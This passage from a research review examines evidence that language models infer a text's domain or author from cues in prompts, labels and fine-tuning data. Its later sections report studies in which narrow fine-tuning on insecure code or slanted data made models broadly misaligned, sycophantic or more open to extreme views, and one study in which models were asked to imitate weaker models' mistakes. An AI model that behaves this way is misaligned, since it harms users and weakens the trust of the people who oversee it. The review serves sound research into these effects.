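| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 93 | 42 |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | 93 | 56 |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 13 | 24 |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 84 | 50 |

With the exact wording, switching to another domain's template cut accuracy from 94 to 40 percent. The base version of the same model fell from 94 to 37 percent, and the smaller post-trained models fell by 41 and 51 percentage points, so neither post-training nor greater size removed the effect. But accuracy on paraphrases in the right domain rose with size, from 53 percent in the smallest model to 84 percent in the largest.

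"Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is a striking but atypical example. The model in the table got only 13 percent of such nonsense sentences right, so the template alone was rarely enough. The model did as well with antonyms as with synonyms, which looks like better evidence that it ignored meaning, but the antonym sentences are odd. In the one for countries, a place is perceived "to lack a superficial detachment with" its country. This phrase may be meaningless, but if not, it means that the two are connected.

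Shaib and colleagues call a template spuriously predictive of a domain when it is much more common in that domain than in the data as a whole. By Bayes' rule, such a template is also real evidence for the domain. If 17 domains are equally common and each has a template found in no other, seeing a template raises the probability of its domain from 1/17 to 1. The vague wording did not otherwise indicate which relation a sentence was about, so a predictor following the mixture formula should have relied on the template.

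Some errors suggest that the models inferred the relation from the template. The 7-billion-weight model completed a sentence about the United Kingdom with "London" when it had the right template, but with "England" when it had the template for countries. It completed a sentence about Catalonia with "Spain" when it had the right template, but with "province" when it had the template for the relation between a thing and its type. "England" and "province" counted as wrong, though both fit the relation that the template suggested. Errors on nonsense sentences were harder to explain this way.

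The experiment is good evidence that a model can infer a domain from grammar, at least after training in which grammar perfectly predicts the domain. It is weaker evidence for confinement. The model had learned that Catalonia is in Spain and left this out, but nothing in the prompt indicated that anyone wanted to know it.

### Models without the special training

Grammar and domain are much more loosely linked in ordinary training data. To test whether ordinary models show the same behavior, Shaib and colleagues used FlanV2, a collection of training tasks in which each task has its own fixed set of instructions. One task is to label the sentiment of a tweet, and another is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They tested OLMo-2-7B, Llama-4-Maverick, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, all now well behind the best models.

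The results varied by model and task. On the tweets, with synonyms in the instructions, accuracy outside the domain was 37 points lower for OLMo-2-7B (from 85 to 48 percent) and 33 points lower for GPT-4o (from 69 to 36 percent). Llama-4-Maverick scored 33 percent both times, but with antonyms its accuracy fell from 67 to 22 percent. On the sentence task, Llama-4-Maverick's accuracy changed by at most 4 points with any variant, while GPT-4o's fell by 12 to 23 points. Some scores rose, such as GPT-4o-mini's on summarising news articles, which went from 47 to 70 percent with antonyms in the instructions.

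The researchers interpret Llama-4-Maverick's steady scores on the sentence task as a sign that it memorised the answers. The model may instead be capable enough to work out the task from the material, even when the instruction makes no sense.

The comparison also has a built-in bias. The researchers could not see which templates had accompanied which inputs in training, so they inferred this from the models' own performance. They counted a template as in-domain for an input if the model answered correctly with the template's exact wording, and as cross-domain if it answered wrongly. A reworded version of a successful prompt will usually do better than a reworded version of a failed one, whatever caused the failure. The drops therefore show that these models are sensitive to wording, but not that they associate grammar with domains. The researchers also note that they could confirm training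 on these tasks only for OLMo-2, and that they did not study reasoning models.

### Telling a model that it is an expert

Users often give a more direct cue by telling a model that it is a lawyer or a doctor. An early experiment made this look useful. For *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (2023), Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues gave MMLU questions to Vicuna-13B, a small chat model, and asked which answer it would choose if it were a particular expert. The model did best as an expert in the exact subject, such as high-school computer science, less well as an expert in another subject from the same broad field, and worst as an expert from a different field.

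That ranking mostly compares experts with each other, while a user wants to know whether naming an expert works better than asking the question alone. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested 162 roles on 2,410 MMLU questions, using nine open models from the Flan-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, all now old. No role did significantly better than the question alone, and some did worse. As in the earlier experiment, roles that matched the question's field did better than roles that did not, but only by about 0.4 percentage points.

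Picking the best role for each question would have raised scores considerably, but the team found no method of choosing a role in advance that was much better than choosing at random. One method used a classifier that identified the question's subject correctly 78 percent of the time. Much of the potential gain may have been luck, because a model that gets 162 attempts at a multiple-choice question has many chances to guess the right answer.

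In more recent experiments, expert roles sometimes reduced accuracy. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, studied six open models, including Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. On MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6 percent without a role to 68.0 percent with a brief expert description and 66.3 percent with a long one. On MT-Bench, where another model marks open-ended tasks out of 10, an expert role suited to the task raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information and 0.60 for science questions, but lowered them by 0.65 for coding.

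Hu and colleagues think that giving a model a role makes it prioritize following instructions, which improves format and tone but interferes with recalling facts. In one of their examples, Mistral-7B correctly calculated the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but got the same question wrong when given the role of a mathematics expert. However, for two models that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, every role improved scores in reasoning, coding and science. This happened whatever the role's field, so the extra text in the prompt seems to have mattered more than the expertise it described.

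In longer answers, a role may change the style more than the content. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions in six fields and Claude Haiku 4.5 score the answers on five-point scales. When a second model chose the most suitable of 38 expert roles, the average score for depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.92, while clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55 and accuracy from 4.05 to about 4.0. Overall scores rose slightly in medicine and psychology and fell slightly in law, finance, science and technology.

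The answers to prompts with roles were also longer and used more specialist terms, which may have led the judging model to rate them as more expert. These results are consistent with domain inference affecting the style of a model's answers but not the facts in them.

Current models still respond to cues that someone else is an expert. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026), models answered a question, read a disagreement labelled as an expert's, and answered again. Across four recent models, including Claude-Opus-4.8 and GPT-5.6-terra, accuracy fell from 88.5 to 83.7 percent in law and from 90.4 to 87.3 percent in medicine. But deferring to an expert means weighing another person's opinion, which is different from imitating the expert.

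### What a plain question already reveals

If models infer a source from the prompt, naming an expert should have little effect on the answer when the question already makes its domain clear. Suppose the wording of a question about negligence provides 10 nats of evidence for law over medicine, which makes the odds about 22,000 to 1. Suppose also that "You are a lawyer" adds 3 nats and "You are a doctor" subtracts 3. The lawyer prompt then raises the probability of law from 99.995 to 99.9998 percent, and the doctor prompt lowers it to 99.9 percent.

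The lack of a benefit from expert roles is therefore compatible with domain inference but isn't evidence for it, because a model that ignored domains would produce the same result. To tell the two possibilities apart, researchers would need questions whose domain is unclear without the role.

The results count against the idea that models answer below their ability unless the prompt asks for an expert. Asking for one could have helped, because a question's subject does not reveal whether the person answering it is competent. It did help models of the GPT-3 generation, which were much more truthful when prompted to answer as Professor Smith. Post-training may have made the cue redundant, since the Assistant is already a knowledgeable character under the persona selection model.

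The results from Zheng and colleagues are also mild evidence against confinement, because models did almost as well with a role from the wrong field as with one from the right field. If a role confined a model to the role's field, a model given the role of a lawyer should have had trouble with medicine. However, the question may have outweighed the role, as in the calculation above. MMLU also lists the correct answer among the options, so the model only has to recognise it. To help the widow's lawyer, a model would have to bring up pharmacology without seeing it in a list.

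None of these studies examined how a role affects questions that need two fields. Researchers could test this by asking the model whether the hospital is liable and having it answer as a lawyer, as a pharmacologist, as an expert witness who knows both fields, and with no role. If confinement limits the model, it should mention the drug's build-up more often as the expert witness than as the lawyer.

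### Playing someone who knows less

Some roles can make a model show less knowledge, although expert roles rarely add any. Salewski and colleagues had ChatGPT describe birds and cars in about 45 words while playing various characters. They removed the bird and car names from the descriptions and had an image classifier match photographs to them. The descriptions worked about twice as well when the expert fitted the subject, such as an ornithologist describing birds or a mechanic describing cars. The classifier was right about 4 percent of the time when ChatGPT played a two-year-old describing cars, and 54.9 percent of the time when it played a 20-year-old.

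The model had the same knowledge each time, so the role must have kept some of it out of the description. The confinement claim requires the same kind of omission, but here the omission was part of following the prompt, since a good imitation of a toddler would not tell apart 196 kinds of car. Under the confinement claim, a model would leave out pharmacology merely because a question sounded legal, even though the user wanted a complete answer.

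A model may also be able to imitate a lack of ability without imitating anyone in particular. In 2026, an independent researcher spent a day testing whether two strong models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, could reproduce weaker models' mistakes without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4o had chosen a wrong option on 105 multiple-choice mathematics questions. With an ordinary prompt, GPT 5.4 chose the same wrong option on 24 of them. When prompted to consider GPT-4o's likely errors first, it matched GPT-4o's wrong answer on 52.

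The name of the weaker model hardly affected the answers, although this result looks like successful imitation. The researcher took questions that two older models had answered differently and changed only which of the two the prompt named. GPT 5.4 kept the same answer 93 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 97 percent. GPT 5.4 had apparently become worse at answering questions in general, and some of its errors happened to match GPT-4o's. Claude Opus 4.6 often predicted that the older model would solve the problem, and then gave the correct answer.

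The researcher also examined the probabilities that an open model, Qwen 3.5 27B, gave each option. Prompting Qwen to imitate an older model made it less confident, but its first choice matched the older model's 56.2 percent of the time, compared with 56.0 percent without the prompt. Flattening Qwen's original probabilities by a fixed rule brought them as close to the older model's as the prompt did.

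A model can imitate a source accurately only if it can estimate well how that source would continue a text. Training data contain many weak answers to mathematics questions, but probably few records of which questions GPT-4o got wrong and how. They contain far more text about law and medicine than about GPT-4o's mistakes, so a failure to imitate one particular model is not much evidence against domain inference. The failure does show that naming a source in a prompt may lead a model to imitate only a general type of source, even when it has learned facts about the named one, as both strong models had learned the release dates of the models they failed to imitate.

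### One problem in several settings

A problem's setting can also suggest a domain. In *A Knapsack by Any Other Name*, Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller (2025) posed three optimisation problems in textbook language and again as everyday stories. The knapsack problem is to choose the most valuable items within a weight limit, and the travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Graph colouring is to colour a set of points with as few colours as possible so that no two connected points share a colour. In one graph colouring story, someone wants to hold as few birthday parties as possible without inviting both members of a former couple to the same party.

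The stories preserve the mathematics exactly. A third version keeps the textbook language but inverts the task, for instance by requiring different colours for points that are *not* connected. The researchers adjusted the details to make the inverted problems equally hard. The table shows the percentage of problems that models solved optimally; the results for the stories are averaged.

| Problem | Model and method | Textbook | Everyday stories | Inverted textbook |
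|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | GPT-4o, written reasoning | 60.0 | 55.3 | 0.7 |
| Graph colouring | GPT-4o, code for a solver | 56.0 | 12.2 | 14.7 |
| Graph colouring | DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 38.0 |
| Knapsack | GPT-4o, written reasoning | 50.0 | 47.8 | 45.3 |
| Knapsack | GPT-4o, code for a solver | 89.3 | 81.8 | 88.7 |
| Knapsack | DeepSeek-R1 | 62.7 | 62.4 | 67.3 |
| Travelling salesman | GPT-4o, written reasoning | 37.3 | 28.2 | 28.0 |
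| Travelling salesman | GPT-4o, code for a solver | 86.0 | 48.9 | 75.3 |
| Travelling salesman | DeepSeek-R1 | 34.7 | 22.7 | 28.0 |

When GPT-4o reasoned in words, the stories reduced its accuracy by only 2 to 9 points. When it wrote code, they reduced it by 44 points on graph colouring and 37 on the travelling salesman problem, even though a separate program did the calculation and GPT-4o only had to turn the story into equations. Its main difficulty was therefore translating an everyday description into a mathematical one, a simple form of cross-domain synthesis.

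A missing domain cue doesn't seem to explain this difficulty. When the researchers added a sentence naming the textbook problem, the gap remained in most conditions. The inverted problems are further evidence, because they have all the cues of a textbook and GPT-4o still solved almost none of the inverted graph-colouring problems by written reasoning. The textbook language doesn't seem to have often led GPT-4o to solve the ordinary problem by mistake. Of its failed answers to inverted problems with written reasoning, only about 10 percent would have been right for the ordinary version.

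DeepSeek-R1 was less sensitive to the stories, and it mentioned the underlying textbook problem about 70 percent of the time. Many of its failures occurred because it reached its length limit before settling on an answer, as it did in 93 of the 100 failed attempts that the researchers reviewed. Some models did better with stories. Qwen3-32B, for example, gained 16 points on graph colouring with one type of prompt. All these models are now old, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence about current ones.

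People are also sensitive to the setting of a problem. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), changing a single word in an everyday problem could make both people and models more or less accurate, and they often made similar errors. A model that imitates people should make such errors too, so the similarity fits the simulator view. But the errors would also be similar if people and models used similar shortcuts.

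*IsoSci* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) compares academic fields using 144 pairs of problems from physics, chemistry, biology and earth science. The two problems in a pair require the same steps but different knowledge. In one pair, a model must find the pressure of a gas in one problem and the acidity of a solution in the other, both by recalling a formula, substituting numbers and calculating.

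The researchers compared models that reason at length with versions or relatives that do not. In 69 cases, the reasoning model improved on a pair of problems by solving at least one that the other model had failed. In 63 of these, it improved on only one of the two. The researchers concluded that reasoning had mainly helped models retrieve knowledge, because better reasoning should have helped with both problems. The figure probably overstates this, since a model cannot improve on a problem its counterpart has already solved. Because each problem needs its own formula, the pairs also cannot show whether a field's wording has any effect by itself.

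*In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026) provides better evidence that a prompt can displace knowledge. Adding ten examples to the prompt lowered accuracy by 15.7 points in economics and 6.2 points in chemistry, raised it by 13.3 points in geoscience, and made no significant difference in biology or physics. The loss in economics and the gain in geoscience appeared in all four models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. The paper attributes both to the examples displacing scientific knowledge that the models would otherwise recall. As under confinement, the models stop using something they know. But the examples apparently affected whether the models recalled scientific knowledge, not which field they recalled it from, so this effect could occur even in a model that did not estimate the domain.

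## Changing the cues in training data

Training data can change the sources a model has learned, or how readily the model draws on each one, whereas a prompt can only select among sources already learned. Some researchers have labelled pre-training documents with their source. Others have fine-tuned finished models on narrow sets of examples that point to an unusual source, then asked them about something else.

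### Labels that name the source

Developers usually train models on the text of web pages without the addresses, so a model has to infer a page's source from its words. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used invented biographies to measure the effect of adding a source label. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. GPT-2-style models trained on each fact 100 times stored about one bit of knowledge per weight.

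The researchers then added junk biographies to the training text. Seven-eighths of the text now described 100 million other people, most of whom appeared no more than once. The model still saw each useful fact 100 times, but its capacity for useful facts fell by as much as a factor of 20. When the researchers put one special token at the start of every useful biography, capacity fell by only a factor of 2. With 300 exposures to each useful fact, capacity fell by a factor of 3 without the token and did not fall with it.

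Useful and junk biographies looked alike, so without the token a model could tell them apart only by recognising the name. Without being told what the token meant, the model apparently learned that facts after it would come up again and were worth storing. Junk about only 1,000 people, repeated many times, did no harm, which suggests that the damage came from facts too rare to learn.

Allen-Zhu and Li compare their token to writing "wikipedia.org" at the top of every Wikipedia paragraph, but they didn't test website names. Their token also separated facts that recur from facts that don't, which is different from separating subjects such as law and medicine.

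Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, trained language models on real web text labeled with website names. For the first 90 percent of training, each document began with the name of its website, such as en.wikipedia.org. The model was not trained to predict the name itself. The last 10 percent used plain documents, so that the model would also work without labels.

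Their main model had 1.6 billion weights and was trained on 160 billion tokens. It averaged 56.7 percent on ten tests of knowledge and common sense, compared with 55.7 percent for a model trained the ordinary way. The ordinary method needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7 percent, so the labels reduced the data needed by a third. Gains also appeared in models with 600 million, 3 billion and 8 billion weights, and on two other collections of web text.

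One point is a small gain, and the team ran each experiment only once. The effect also varied by test, with scores rising 5.2 points on one science test and falling 1.6 on a test of social common sense. The labels didn't make the model better at predicting ordinary text either. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error on unseen documents, was 13.3, compared with 13.2 for the ordinary model.

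The team also varied the label, with these results:

| Label during training | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| Website name | 56.7 |
| Full web address | 56.8 |
| Ending only, such as "org" | 56.2 |
| A random string for each website | 56.7 |
| A short topic written by another model | 56.6 |

Random strings worked as well as real names, so the labels only had to show which documents belonged together. Gao and colleagues offer two possible reasons why this helps, but don't claim to know which is right. The model may learn which groups to give more of its capacity, as in the biography experiment, or the groups may help it organise what it learns. Topics worked about as well as websites, which is notable for the simulator view because a topic is closer to a domain than a website is.

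### Do models rely on the labels?

Gao and colleagues found that their model still responded to labels after training. When they put an invented website name suited to each test in front of the questions, the average score of the model trained with labels rose from 56.7 to 57.2 percent, while the ordinary model's hardly changed.

Without worked examples in the prompt, some effects were larger. On a test of common sense, the labelled model scored 54.7 percent with no website name, 60.9 percent with a trivia site's name, and 53.6 percent with the name of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. The trivia site's name must have brought out answers that the model could already produce, as Professor Smith did with models of the GPT-3 generation. The evidence that a bad source suppresses knowledge is weaker. The 4chan label lowered scores on four tests by 0.6 to 2.9 points, but each test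 had at most 1,000 questions, so chance could account for much of the drop.

Models that rely on labels can perform poorly without them. One that saw labels throughout training, with no plain documents at the end, averaged only 50.3 percent when the team tested it without labels. A toy experiment in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) helps to explain why. Its models learned artificial languages whose hidden rules varied from document to document. Training with labels for those rules made models worse at inferring them from a short unlabelled prompt. With longer prompts, they caught up with models that had never seen labels.

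This is what one would expect if prediction normally forces a model to learn to infer the source. A label gives the model the source directly, so it gets less practice at reading weak clues. One would expect the same from the mixture formula, because a reliable label puts nearly all of the posterior on one source before the text begins. These results are good evidence for the inference claim, though they come from small models and the labels mostly marked websites, which often cover many fields.

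### Old bird names and free markets

Fine-tuning data can suggest a source without naming it. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues in which training a model on outdated bird names led it to take on a 19th-century persona, although the training examples were only about birds. Betley and colleagues called this weird generalization.

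A short calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a network keeps a score for each source and turns the scores into probabilities as a transformer does with its scores for tokens. Each training answer then pushes a source's score up or down by an amount proportional to

P(source | question, answer) − P(source | question)

Training strengthens a source if the answer raises that source's probability. Suppose the network gives a Victorian naturalist a probability of 1 percent and the modern Assistant 99 percent. The naturalist uses the old name for a bird half the time, and the Assistant uses it once in a thousand times. If the answer contains the old name, the naturalist's probability rises to about 83 percent, so training pushes the naturalist's score up strongly. If the network uses the same scores for every question, the naturalist also becomes more likely to answer a question about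 recent inventions.

But training could fit the same data by teaching the modern Assistant some old names without changing the scores, and the persona would then stay modern. The bird result suggests that at least part of what training changed was the choice of source.

Political opinions can spread in a similar way. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, on answers to 200 questions about economics. One version of the answers favoured free markets and another leaned left. Both used dry academic prose and mentioned no parties or politicians. The fine-tuned models shifted in the matching direction on criminal justice, the environment, cultural taste, and everyday matters such as holidays and food. Their accuracy on school mathematics stayed within a point of the original model's.

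Another of their datasets separated voice from content by giving accurate food safety advice in the tone of a wellness magazine, with talk of purity and contamination. After training on it, the model's score for pushing back against dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. Since the advice was accurate, the model seems to have learned something about the kind of writer who uses that tone.

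Some results fit a coherent character less well. Graham and colleagues also scored the models' answers to leading questions for extreme views. The free-market model's score for right-wing extremism rose from 0.09 to 0.28, as one might expect, but its score for left-wing extremism also rose, from 0.11 to 0.31. The left-leaning model did not score much higher on the same left-wing questions, at 0.37. A free-market economist should not become more open to violent revolution, so part of the change may be that the model became more willing in general to go along with whatever a question invited.

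If fine-tuning changes which source a model infers, putting the same examples in a prompt should have a similar effect. Graham and colleagues found that it did, though the shift was smaller, which they take as a sign that fine-tuning amplifies the tendency. However, their prompts contained only five examples, while fine-tuning went through all 200 four times, and more evidence should move a posterior further whether or not fine-tuning amplifies the tendency.

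In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B harmless biographical facts about Hitler, adding them one at a time as questions and answers in the prompt. After about ten facts, the model began to identify as Hitler, and its score for good behaviour on unrelated questions dropped from about 92 to 53. The change followed an S-shaped curve. A posterior probability should behave like this, since each fact adds to the log odds, and equal steps in log odds trace an S when plotted as probabilities. Other processes with a threshold would give a similar curve, so the shape alone doesn't prove that the model follows Bayes' rule. But no weights changed, so the model must have responded to the source that the prompt implied.

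### Astronomy before Copernicus

Most fine-tuning experiments measure only the final answers, so it is hard to tell whether training changed the choice of source or what each source would write. De Bernardis (2026) measured the two separately in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*. De Bernardis fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on astronomy and philosophy from before Copernicus, including Ptolemy, Aristotle and the medieval textbook writer Sacrobosco. The model then completed 112 unfinished sentences five times each, giving 560 continuations. Many of the sentences concerned things astronomers of any period could have observed, such as planets that seem to move backwards.

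Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled the framing and stance of each continuation. The framing was premodern if the explanation used devices such as celestial spheres or epicycles, and modern if it used orbits around the Sun. The stance was Earth-centred, Sun-centred (including any clear statement that the Earth moves) or ambiguous. A text could have a premodern framing without taking a stance. The table gives percentages before fine-tuning and after 1,000 steps.

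| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Premodern framing | 30.9 | 65.4 |
| Earth-centred, among all continuations | 8.2 | 15.9 |
| Earth-centred, among those with premodern framing | 24.3 | 23.5 |
| Sun-centred, among all continuations | 21.4 | 2.7 |
| Sun-centred, among those with premodern framing | 12.7 | 2.2 |
| Sun-centred, among those with modern framing | 68.7 | 66.7 |

Earth-centred answers nearly doubled, but within the premodern framing their share hardly changed. Almost no continuation outside that framing was Earth-centred. The overall rate is therefore close to a product of two numbers:

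P(Earth-centred) ≈ P(premodern) × P(Earth-centred | premodern)

This is the mixture formula with a near-zero term left out. If fine-tuning only reweights a mixture, the first factor changes and the second stays the same. Multiplying the old share of 24.3 percent by the new premodern rate of 65.4 percent gives 15.9 percent, which is the rate De Bernardis observed. If fine-tuning had instead taught the model that the Earth stands still, Earth-centred answers should have become more common within the premodern framing and begun to appear in modern explanations.

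The Sun-centred answers fit the formula less well. If their share within the premodern framing had stayed at 12.7 percent, they would have made up at least 8 percent of all continuations after fine-tuning, but they made up only 2.7 percent. Fine-tuning therefore also changed what the model wrote within the premodern framing, mostly by replacing statements that the Earth moves with ambiguous ones. The formula could still fit if premodern writers were divided into finer groups, some of which know about the Earth's motion, but the simulator view is hard to refute when its sources can be chosen this freely. The steady figure for modern framing adds little support, because De Bernardis's percentages imply that fewer than 25 of the 560 continuations still had that framing after training.

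The main result also warrants caution because the prompts imitated old scholarly prose, which made a premodern answer more likely from the start. De Bernardis reports two different premodern rates for the original model, 30.9 and 35.2 percent, although the results for the four prompt types average 30.9. The labels also overlap in meaning, since premodern devices belong mostly to Earth-centred astronomy. Under stricter definitions of both labels, the Earth-centred share within the premodern framing again held steady, at 32 percent before training and 33 percent after, while premodern framing rose from 23 to 56 percent.

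In a second experiment, De Bernardis trained a much smaller model, with 110 million weights, from scratch on old books with the astronomy filtered out. Fine-tuning it on the same premodern texts reduced Earth-centred answers from 3.3 to 1.9 percent. Ambiguous answers rose from 41 to 55 percent, and hedges such as "it would seem" became more common. The small model apparently learned the cautious style of scholastic writing better than its doctrine, which suggests that a model can pick up a source's style without its beliefs.

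### Inference or the easiest change?

Supporters of the simulator view argue that a training set is evidence about who would have written it, and they regard experiments like these as strong confirmation. Their central example is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues found this effect in models trained to write code with undisclosed security holes. A helpful assistant would rarely write such code, but a saboteur or an internet troll might, and a troll would be unpleasant on other subjects too. The effect largely disappeared when the requests in the training data gave a legitimate reason for the holes, such as a class on computer security. This is good evidence for the argument, because the code was still insecure and only its author's likely motive had changed.

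The argument is less convincing as a prediction. A spy might also write insecure code and then behave perfectly in every other conversation, and a lecturer might write it as an exercise. The simulator view doesn't specify in advance how probable each author is, so it is easier to apply once the result is known. Ye and colleagues tested how well people can foresee such effects by having machine-learning researchers read 64 training sets and choose which behaviour each would cause. The researchers were right 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A leading language model was right 86 percent of the time, so the texts contained usable clues. The test provides little evidence about the simulator view, because nobody asked the researchers to apply it and many of the training sets came from a search for data with surprising effects.

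A rival explanation is that fine-tuning makes the simplest broad change that fits the data. Learning to give harmful advice on everything may take a smaller adjustment than learning to give it only about medicine. Graham and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which the general solution was easier for the model. This explanation doesn't require the model to infer an author. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* provides some support for it. None of the 29 training schedules it compares, all on one model and one kind of data, fitted the training data equally well or better while causing less misbehaviour elsewhere.

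Training only a model's last layers, however, can make what it learns narrower. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about subjects such as medicine and measured how often they gave unsafe advice about others. When training could change every layer, the rates of unsafe advice on the trained subject and on other subjects rose together. They followed roughly the same curve in all the models, whatever the learning rate or length of training. Anything that reduced the spread to other subjects also reduced what the model learned about the original one. But when training changed only the last three layers, a model could learn to give unsafe medical advice while giving much less unsafe advice about home repairs. Changing only the first three layers produced more spread.

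This result is hard to explain if fine-tuning simply updates a belief about the author. The training texts were the same in each case, and so was the evidence about who wrote them, yet the effect depended on which weights could change. The rival explanation accounts for this more easily, because restricting training to certain layers changes which solutions are easy to learn. Sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them too readily, however, spread to new subjects almost completely whichever layers the team trained.

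*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) raises a harder problem for both explanations. It applies the same fine-tuning on insecure code to copies of a model saved at different points in pre-training. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction changed repeatedly as pre-training went on. If the model were steadily getting better at inferring authors, the direction should not change so often. The rival explanation can account for these reversals if the easiest change depends on the model's internal state when fine-tuning starts, but then the outcome can't be predicted from the data alone.

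Other evidence fits both explanations. According to *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), narrow fine-tuning biases a model's internal activity even on the first few words of random text. Adding that bias to a model makes it write text similar to the fine-tuning data. A crude change that is always active would produce these results, but so would a change in the prior, because random text gives the model no evidence about its source and so leaves it with its starting assumptions.

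Subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that never mention it, is a harder case for the simulator view. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which sequences of numbers were enough to pass on a trait. Nobody reading the numbers could tell what sort of character wrote them. A supporter could reply that the source is the first model, but a source that only a network can recognise does little to help people predict what training will do.

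The two explanations overlap, because in a network that already represents sources, making one source more likely is itself a simple, broad change. They disagree about cases where the most probable author would behave differently from a model given the easiest adjustment, and in those cases the layer experiments favour the easiest-adjustment explanation. There is much stronger evidence that models infer a source from the text they are given, because it also comes from prompts and labels, where no fine-tuning is involved.

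Almost all of this evidence concerns the inference claim. Neither Gao and colleagues' tests nor the fine-tuning experiments were designed to test whether models can combine fields. The fine-tuning experiments do show that training in one field can affect answers in another. Training on economics can change a model's answers about food, and training on medicine can change its advice about home repairs. But in these cases the model carries over an attitude or a way of writing. Synthesis is harder because it requires the model to use one field's facts or methods correctly in another.

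## Combining facts learned from separate documents

Few documents cover both pharmacology and negligence law, so a model that uses both in one answer usually has to combine facts it learned from separate texts. Researchers study the simplest version of this task with two-hop questions, which require combining two facts. They can teach a model each fact in a separate document. In a question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", for example, John Lennon links the two facts and is called the bridge entity.

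Researchers usually ask each question both with and without a chain of thought. When the model can write out its reasoning, it can write "John Lennon" and then answer an ordinary question about Lennon's wife. Otherwise, it must identify Lennon and recall his wife internally before answering. If a model has learned both facts but succeeds only with a chain of thought, it has trouble combining the facts rather than remembering them.

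Tests that use real facts can overstate a model's ability to combine them. For example, a model might be asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, which texts about Johansson often mention, so the model could get it right without working out the year. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues removed questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. A stricter solution is to test models on invented facts.

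### Invented couples

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 married couples. For example, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question is where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 of the couples, the training data also included the two-hop question with its answer, both with and without a chain of thought, so that the models could learn to combine the two facts. For the other 243, it included only the two separate facts, and the researchers saved the two-hop questions for the test. They phrased every question in 30 ways because models learn a fact more reliably when they see it in varied wording.

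They fine-tuned four models that are now old: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four recalled the separate facts almost perfectly and answered most of the new two-hop questions correctly when they could reason in writing. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance. For the two open models, Llama and Qwen, the researchers could also measure the probability given to the right city. It was about the same as for a city taken at random from the other answers, so these two models didn't have even a faint tendency towards the right answer.

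When Balesni and colleagues instead put both facts about a couple in the same training document, Llama 3 8B answered some of the two-hop questions correctly without written reasoning. Unrelated text between the facts could lower its accuracy, but its predictions stayed better than chance. It also had some success without fine-tuning when the prompt contained both facts, mixed with facts about ten other couples.

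When the two facts share a document in training, the model may succeed without chaining them. If "Showing" regularly follows "Russ" in the same text, the model can learn to associate them directly, without going through Hay. When both facts are in the prompt, the model doesn't have to retrieve anything from its weights, which makes combining them easier.

In the last experiment, only one of the two facts was invented. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B facts such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked about real properties of the bridge entity, such as who created her favourite language, which the model had learned in pre-training. Nadia Hassan-Virtanen doesn't exist, so no pre-training document could have linked her to Scala's creator. Across 17 sets of invented facts, covering matters such as favourite languages and countries of birth, the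 model correctly answered more than 99 percent of the questions about the invented facts and about 65 percent of those about the real ones. Without written reasoning, it got about 20 percent of the two-hop questions right, roughly a third of the 64 percent or so that perfect chaining would have given.

These results fit poorly with the confinement claim. The questions on which the models failed completely required combining two facts from the same saga, and the prompts named the saga. Some of the questions they could answer required combining a fact about an invented person's tastes with one about the history of computing. The two experiments differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that combining facts from different subjects is easier, but crossing subjects can't have caused the complete failure.

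### Practice that doesn't carry over

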